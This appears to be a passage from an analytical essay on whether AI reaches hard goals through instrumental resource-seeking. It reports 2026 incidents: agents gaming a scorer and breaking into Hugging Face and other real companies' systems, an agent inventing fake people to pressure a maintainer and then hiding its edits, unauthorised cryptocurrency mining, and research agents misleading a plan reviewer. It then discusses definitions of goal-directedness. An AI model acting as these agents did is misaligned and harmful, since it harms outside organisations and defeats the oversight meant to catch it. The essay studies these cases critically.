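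OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without communicating with the others. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt proposed rating an AI's work hour by hour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service that supplied software. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

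Within hours of setting up this message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. So they looked for ways to swap the target for an easier one, falsify their own records or interfere with the grading. They went into Hugging Face mainly to look for records that would show how the scorer worked.

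The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They didn't need to do any of this, even to cheat. When Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, they still had no general way to fool the scorer they had imagined.

On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own software service. OpenAI's staff then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The agents had therefore acquired resources that other agents could use for other tasks, and that remained available until people removed them.

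### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
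| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for the analysis, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials come closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Some agents reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to their peers, without having a definite use in mind. By contrast, one agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer, but did not lead the attack, hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the test targets. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. An agent that valued broad access for whatever might come up later would have had a reason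 to stay. But this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

Self-preservation is also on Bostrom's list, yet some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs so that others could learn from the results. Many of them believed they had already ruined their chance of passing and had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to volunteer. OpenAI had trained the main model in the attack to collaborate with other agents, and this training may have carried over to agents it was never supposed to interact with.

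Many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the attack. One agent refused to take part, and another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart the company's machines. Such restraint was rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, nevertheless told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do.

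### How training rewarded the habit

OpenAI traced the behaviour to May, when agents in training began looking for ways around blocked tasks. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't reach, so it tried to break into the shared software service to get onto the internet. Another needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach either, and left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it.

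Neither of these tasks was a hacking test, where hacking might be expected. The search for the protein file resembles routine work that an AI might do in cancer research. Asking a colleague for a missing file is usually good practice, but this agent asked through a channel it had improvised on equipment meant for something else.

A third agent had to publish a post on a practice website and make it show a particular time, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and used it to change the time. Here the unauthorised route did achieve the stated objective, and training rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

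### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each agent's objective was to find a flag hidden in a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that the agent had no internet access but didn't limit where it could look. The agents did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

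In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 struggled to reach its fictional target and attacked a real company of the same name, where it obtained credentials and got into a database. It eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on in all four runs. In another run, an internal test model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that this target was real.

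In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a booby-trapped software package that the fictional company might install. Publishing it required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The agent couldn't find a free phone number, so it tried several ways of getting money to buy one. Its objective had nothing to do with money, but it came to seek money by working out what each step required, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. After failing to get any, it found a free email provider that worked and went back to the package. It sought money only for a specific need, much as GLM-5.1 transferred only the 500 credits that its task lacked.

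The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The agent took that company's credentials and used them. The public software registry removed the package after about an hour.

Anthropic reports no evidence that any of the models was pursuing its own goal, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a reasonable account of agents that sincerely believed the outside world was part of an exercise. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that a company was real, though in two runs it persuaded itself that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed.

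### The 122 runs with live internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to measure what they could do. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

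The fake identities mentioned in the discussion of escape come from these runs. A Mythos 5 agent invented people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Like the AI that acquires influence over a hospital board, but on a smaller scale, the agent tried to get around someone who had the authority to say no. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without a specific instruction to deceive.

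In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules, which would make these runs resemble the tests with a blocked route. But in other runs agents strayed even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise as intended, so a blocked route can't be the whole explanation. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model also mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. AISI is not certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

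No agent achieved its most serious aims, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But one agent left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and reused. As with the keys at OpenAI, agents could benefit from resources they had not acquired themselves.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The case closest to literal resource acquisition involves ROME, an agent model trained by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow*, the paper that introduced ROME at the end of 2025, reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team checked the alert times against its training records and found that they matched periods when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money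 by performing calculations.

The team says its tasks neither asked for this nor required it. If so, the usual explanation for the other incidents does not apply, because the agent was not trying to get around an obstacle and mining did not improve its score. Computing power and money are also the kinds of resources that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

However, the account is brief and doesn't show that the agent had any plan for the proceeds. Intruders often use hijacked servers to mine cryptocurrency, and people have written a great deal about it. A model trained on such writing might start mining in imitation of what it describes, without having worked out that money would help it. Deciding between these explanations would require reading the agent's reasoning from before it began to mine.

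### Instrumental convergence or reward hacking

Agents built by different developers for different tasks sought many of the same things: credentials, internet access, other people's machines and help from other agents. Some people see this as an early sign of instrumental convergence. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do that. But this is very close to the argument for instrumental convergence, which doesn't require an AI to want anything beyond its task.

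OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, brought on by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The test conditions clearly mattered, since in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding program it uses in its products could cut the tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. But according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

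The two explanations are compatible, because reward hacking describes the Hugging Face agents' goal, a passing score, and instrumental convergence describes how they pursued it, by acquiring access. But the explanations lead to different predictions about agents that can already pass. If agents acquire access only in response to failure, these agents should ignore credentials they happen to find. If agents acquire access because it is generally useful, some of these agents should keep the credentials. Researchers could test this safely in a simulation by leaving credentials where agents with solvable tasks would find them.

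Faulty conditions also occur outside tests. Any long research project will include files that nobody can open, instructions that contain mistakes and questions that turn out to have no answer. A laboratory can have someone ready to change a task when told it is impossible. Most of these tests had no such person, but the arrangement helped in *ImpossibleBench*.

These incidents are good evidence that agents will sometimes take resources in ways that harm other people when they are stuck, but much weaker evidence that hard objectives require it. The Hugging Face agents spent days on a break-in that didn't help them, and the AISI agent failed to deceive the maintainer. The clearest success was changing the time on a post, which was not a hard objective.

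### Unknown base rates

These reports cannot be combined into a single rate because they measure different things. AISI opened the internet to its agents and counted any action outside the scope of the test. It found such actions in about 8% of runs. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations. It found them in 6 of 141,006 runs in which an agent could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. The ten AISI runs with unsanctioned actions were also not fully independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind.

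The share of agents that attacked in the Hugging Face incident also depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. Among agents already established on the message board, the share was over 90%. The 3.5% figure is low partly because few agents found the board, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if most agents could talk to one another.

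Selective reporting can make it look more or less common than it is for agents to stray from their tasks. Nobody publishes a report when an agent does its job, so news readers will overestimate how often agents stray. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Without the number of comparable runs, readers can't tell whether 44 cases amount to a high rate or a very low one.

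Other incidents go unnoticed. Anthropic found its breaches months after the earliest of them, and only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not detected anything. People can also see an incident and fail to recognise it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced unusual network activity to agents using the software service as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the test.

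Decisions about which models to release also affect the record of incidents. OpenAI says the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype it did not intend to release. If developers hold back the models that stray most, incidents in public use will understate how often the most capable systems leave their assigned route. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To estimate a rate, companies would also have to count runs without incidents.

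## Hard objectives that AI has reached, and how

Many of the agents in those incidents were stuck, or believed they were. People who expect AI to succeed by ordinary methods can point instead to its past achievements. For each one, it matters which method the system used, who supplied the resources and who checked the result.

### Go and protein folding

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, commentators at first thought its 37th move was a mistake, and AlphaGo's own model of human play put the chance of a person choosing it at about 1 in 10,000. Like Deep Blue's best moves, the move was surprising, but it was a legal move in the game and so part of an expected route to winning.

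AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, can predict the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids, which biologists had been trying to do for about fifty years. In a 2020 contest whose organisers held back the measured shapes, its second version was about as accurate as laboratory methods for many of the proteins. It had learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that biologists had measured over several decades, and Google's parent company paid for the computers. Biologists had long tried to predict shapes by computer, so this route was expected too. AlphaFold also had no way to gather resources, because it outputs only the coordinates of atoms.

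### Mathematics

Most of the recent successes are in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, but on a corrected set of 43 problems, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. The people who wrote the problems knew the answers, and OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 solutions in the version GPT-5 Pro attempted. Tier 4 measures skill at methods mathematicians already use, but its problems are not hard objectives in the sense used here.

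A second set, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652, taking only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The AI has to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 within a budget of $300 per problem. All attempts together reportedly solved five, using more than $220,000 of computing, or about $44,000 per solution.

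The test leaves little room for any other route. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the AI can run commands inside a sealed environment that holds mathematical software and the text of 476,000 papers but has no internet connection. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the statement Epoch set. An agent could not have obtained more computing power even if it had tried, so its good behaviour here is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

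By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions. Many came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and followed one fixed procedure for most of the results. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who would treat that claim as unverified until others can run the model.

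Checking the manuscripts will take much longer than producing them did. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought only seven were relevant, one of which had a Lean proof.

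People still have to check an AI's work even when it includes a Lean proof. In September OpenAI announced that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI has since claimed to have solved part of another prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics. It is withholding that 1,147-page proof while five physicists check it.

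Checking a proof by computer doesn't show where its ideas came from. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. A Lean proof can't settle that dispute, because it would pass the check even if a model had reached it by an unauthorised route, such as taking the central idea from somebody's private work.

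The release doesn't show that the model is reliable either. If each group of results answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing for about 9% of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems on which the model failed. An AI that solved nearly all such problems might work quite differently from this one.

Mathematicians are also adopting AI as a tool. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

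### The enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system with repeats like those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind much of modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the agents had "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. Those scientists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours picking out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

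A biologist would have searched in much the same way. Anthropic says the analysis would have taken an experienced biologist weeks to months. Anthropic supplied the computing power and a laboratory, where human scientists do all the physical work, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and no journal has reviewed the finding.

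Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished research contains essentially the same finding. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If that material reached the agents, they discovered less than Anthropic claimed and used research the Copenhagen team had not agreed to let them use. If it did not, two groups found the same pattern independently, which would be good evidence that the method was ordinary.

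### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents have also done alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents had to find training methods that would reduce each fault without making the model much less capable.

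For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, and used it to train a small language model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it where the others could build on it. The agent then started again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had already tried.

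The score came from three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for the fault. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 34%. A method that closed none of the gap on even one test scored zero, so an agent couldn't do well by working on only one test.

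For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. But the agents only reduced the faults and did not eliminate them. In a side experiment on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed less than 30% of the gap.

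Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced human researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours, and collected 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

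The winning methods were of familiar kinds. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on published work. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another, which is a standard technique. This closely matches the prediction that AI will reach hard objectives through ordinary research, done faster and in greater quantity.

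The agents broke the rules in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data to imitate the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Some attempts did more than one of these. None of them produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported, so the successes did not depend on cheating, as far as the monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, could detect.

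### Whether this is the research Soares feared

Soares told Karnofsky that he expected trouble when a researcher's instructions don't cover her situation and she has to ask what she is trying to achieve and why. The agents never reached that point, because people had already decided which faults mattered and built tests for them, and the agents could see from their score after every attempt whether they were making progress. They chose their methods but didn't need to reconsider their goal. By Soares's description, this is mostly not the kind of research he thought would be dangerous.

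Chen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because they are relatively safe to automate, and they warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research. Karnofsky had said that Soares should change his mind if an unreflective AI became the main contributor to a good alignment paper. These agents devised the training methods, but people framed the question, designed the experiment and wrote the paper. It is debatable whether repeatedly trying to raise a score counts as the real wrestling with a problem that Karnofsky asked for.

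The agent's eight attempts to mislead the reviewer resemble what Soares predicted, because the agent treated a check on its work as something to get around. In one case, it reasoned about a banned plan, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". This happened in only 0.5% of attempts at the tasks, but the tasks were short and the agents worked under close supervision. Chen and colleagues say that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring.

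In another test, closer to how a company might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Both scores cover only the ten faults, so the models could have others that nobody thought to test for.

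Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how automated alignment research could fail without any agent seeking power. Much of alignment research consists of tasks where it is hard to tell good work from bad. Even agents that did these tasks in the expected way could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust a successor they had failed to align, and the result would be a catastrophe.

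### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the kind of work that Chen and colleagues left out, also using Claude Opus 4.8. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days to write a paper good enough for such a conference. It had its own computer, full internet access, processors for its experiments and $3,000 to spend on calls to the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

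They rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small data sets, many handmade or artificial, and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats to their findings and carried on. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

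Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000, although the instructions encouraged both to use what was left. Both also stopped with hours left, even though their papers fell short of their own standard. This counts against the idea that capable agents routinely accumulate resources. It's much weaker evidence about an AI that reliably achieves hard objectives, because these agents failed. Soares could reply that they failed because they lacked the persistence he thinks such objectives require.

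The failures fit his view that good research requires reflection. When an approach failed, the agents rarely looked for another way to get what they had wanted from it. But they also chose poor data and ignored plain instructions, which has little to do with reflecting on goals. There were only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

The same model did well when it received a score after each attempt, and badly when it had to judge for itself whether it had improved. In cancer research, a laboratory can measure within days how well a molecule binds to a protein. But it takes ten years to find out whether a treatment keeps patients alive for ten years, and an AI would have to judge a great many choices for itself before then.

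### Ngo's list in late 2026

Ngo's list of tasks provides another way to see how far the record reaches:

| Task | What AI has done |
|---|---|
| Beat a grandmaster at chess | Done, by ordinary chess moves |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Disputed, with no agreed test |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Not done, but OpenAI claims a weaker result |
| Found a billion-dollar company | No known case of an AI doing so by itself |
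| Cure cancer | Not done |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Not done |
| Take over the USA | Not done |
| Solve the alignment problem | Not done, though agents have reduced some measurable faults |
| Take over the galaxy | Not done |

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the Riemann zeta function never equals zero when the real part of its input is greater than 1/2. OpenAI claims to have proved this for real parts greater than 7/8, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians had not confirmed the result when the article was published.

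The only task that AI has clearly completed is the one where Ngo was most confident that the argument for unfriendly plans fails. The task next closest to completion is in mathematics, the field that worried Yudkowsky least. Neither would have to change his mind, because AI has not yet completed any task on which their expectations might differ.

### Who chose the problems and paid for the computers

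In most of these successes, somebody could check the result clearly, and the work involved little contact with the world. The rules of Go determine the winner, Lean checks proofs, and benchmarks score a trained model in minutes. By DaemonicSigil's test of difficulty and entanglement, these are tasks a safe system could do. The search for enzymes involved the most contact with the world, but people did all the work outside the computer.

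People also chose most of the problems, and could favour ones that suited the systems they had. Bloom's 68 problems are better evidence because he chose them for difficulty and interest. Astra solved only two of them within the budget. In OpenAI's October release, the model may have posed some of the questions itself. Several mathematicians suggested this because they doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of some of the very specific questions it answered. OpenAI did not respond to Scientific American's question about this.

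Developers supplied the resources in every case. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the famous prize problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Because OpenAI had already paid for the computing, its model had much less reason to acquire hardware than the machine Minsky imagined.

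So hard objectives may well require large resources, a premise of the argument for instrumental convergence, without requiring the AI to acquire them itself. These systems were close to the case Mowshowitz conceded, in which an AI already has what it needs to solve the problem directly. An AI working on cancer would need things besides computers, such as patients, hospital staff and regulators' approval, and a company can't buy all of those in advance.

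## What the answer means for the concept of goal-directedness

Suppose a later system cures cancer using the kinds of experiments, trials and grant applications that oncologists already use. It keeps going when compounds and trials fail, but it never takes a forbidden shortcut, even one that would save a year. Someone could call this system fully goal-directed, goal-directed with limits on its means, or less goal-directed than a system that would have taken the shortcut.

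Researchers define goal-directedness in ways that support all three descriptions. The choice of definition doesn't change what the system does, but it may determine whether an argument that goal-directed systems are dangerous applies to it.

### A comparative advantage at taking over the world

In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo said that people use "agency" to mean something close to having a comparative advantage at tasks like taking over the world. In economics, a lawyer who types faster than her assistant still has a comparative advantage in law if she is even further ahead of him at law.

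Suppose an AI is a thousand times better than people at biology and twice as good at gaining power. Its comparative advantage is in biology, so by Ngo's account it has little agency. The same would be true of the system that cured cancer if its abilities were similarly uneven. Yet this AI would still beat people at gaining power, a limit of the account that Ngo acknowledged. His account also considers what a system is good at but not what it is willing to do, so an AI whose greatest talent was politics would count as highly agentic even if it always asked permission.

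One commenter questioned Ngo's comparison with evolution, arguing that humans may have taken over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis only because few cared about the hypothesis. A fairer test would compare an imagined history in which humanity devoted itself to mathematics with one devoted to conquest. The commenter added that arthropods, or even plants, may have taken over the world before humans did. Few people would call plants agents, so agency must involve more than success at taking over the world.

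### Coherence and flexibility

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about two standard arguments for catastrophe, adapts an account of goal-directedness from the philosopher Samir Okasha's work on evolution. On this account, a system has goals if it is internally coherent and behaviourally flexible. This means that, in a given setting, its parts all push toward the same outcome and it can get around obstacles to that outcome.

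In the essay's main example, experimenters train a rat to walk three steps to a lever and press it for food. Then they move the rat six steps away. Anyone who expects the rat to walk six steps and press the lever, rather than walk three steps and paw the air, is treating it as having a goal. An ant infected with a certain parasite is not coherent, because it forages for its own benefit but climbs a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it and complete the parasite's life cycle. A cactus is coherent but inflexible. Its spines deter animals, but it grows them even in a greenhouse.

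The system that cured cancer is coherent and flexible, so on this account it fully qualifies as having a goal. The essay compares such systems to a sprinter who wants to win but wouldn't poison her rivals, even if she could get away with it. She values the medal partly because it shows how well she runs, so winning by poison wouldn't give her what she wants.

The essay distinguishes having goals from what it calls consequentialist planning. A consequentialist planner has preferences about the world that stay the same across tasks and extend beyond the current one, and it picks its actions to satisfy them. According to the essay, Barnett and Gillen show at most that a capable AI pursues some outcome in each task. Stories about AI systems that scheme against their developers require the AI to pursue the same outcome in every task, which doesn't follow.

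A commenter replied that a goal confined to one task could still be dangerous. If a typo in a page of instructions turned one copy of an AI into a paperclip maximiser, that copy could hack other computers and give the same page to many more copies, so the goal would outlast the task.

### Having goals weakly or strongly

Some researchers have tried to derive goal-directedness from rationality. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. If she pays a penny for each swap, then after three swaps she has the fruit she started with and three pennies fewer. According to coherence arguments, an agent can avoid such losses only by acting as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. A very capable AI would presumably remove flaws like this, so it would look like a maximiser, and many people consider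 maximisers dangerous.

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replied that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Imagine a robot that only twitches. Write h for everything that has happened so far and a for the robot's next movement:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's program calls for a after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot earns a point at every step, and any other behaviour would earn fewer, so it maximises U. We therefore can't predict whether an AI will cure cancer, gather resources or twitch just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. Shah was arguing only against inferring goal-directedness from intelligence. He treated the claim that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems as separate.

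The post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step, arguing that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another available one in some respect and better in none.

Grace (2021) defended a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. In the discussion with Shah that followed, she distinguished having goals weakly (having some drive toward something at least some of the time) from having them strongly (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). She argued that weak goals tend to become strong ones, because a creature that twitches from conflicting urges could satisfy more of them by reforming itself. Shah agreed that this made sense for systems that already have weak goals, but neither of them knew how strong the tendency would be.

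An agent's attempt to make its preferences coherent may also fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is inconsistent, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so it is no more coherent than before.

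Grace uses "pseudo-agents" for systems that push toward an outcome without maximising a utility function. Exact maximisation takes too much computation for any physical system, so people are pseudo-agents too. She describes a rough scale on which an ordinary thermostat is at the bottom, a thermostat that also controls the windows is higher, and a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire is far higher. A machine made of a huge number of if-then rules, which is low on the scale, might reliably tidy a house. But Grace wouldn't expect it to find "new and strange routes" to a tidy house, or to succeed reliably in novel circumstances.

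A system that cures cancer has to succeed in novel circumstances, so it can't be like the tidying machine. It is closer to Grace's example of an AI that acts like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. That AI plans strategically and forecasts the market, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because nobody designed it to behave that way. Whether such a system is strongly goal-directed depends on how one states its goal. It passes up effective ways to "cure cancer", but it may pursue the goal "cure cancer by permitted means" as consistently as any system could.

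### How well a goal predicts behaviour

One reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, suggested calling a system goal-directed if describing it by its goal is a shorter way to predict what it does. This would exclude the twitching robot, because its utility function only restates its program.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a formula based on a similar idea. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. For each level of success at a proposed goal, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve that level. This gives a set of models that assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves it. They keep whichever model best predicts the system's actual choices, and calculate:

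score = average over the system's behaviour of the sum, over its decisions, of [log m − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of options at a decision, and m is the probability the model assigned to the option the system chose. Subtracting log(1/n) removes the part of the score that a blind guess would get.

In one example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also assigns that choice 80% probability. The model's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision with two options.

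The score adds up over decisions, so it can be much higher for a long project. Success also raises the score more when the goal is difficult. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four. The agent still behaved optimally, but its score for that goal fell because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. A system that reliably cured cancer would therefore provide strong evidence of goal-directedness, even if all its methods were ordinary.

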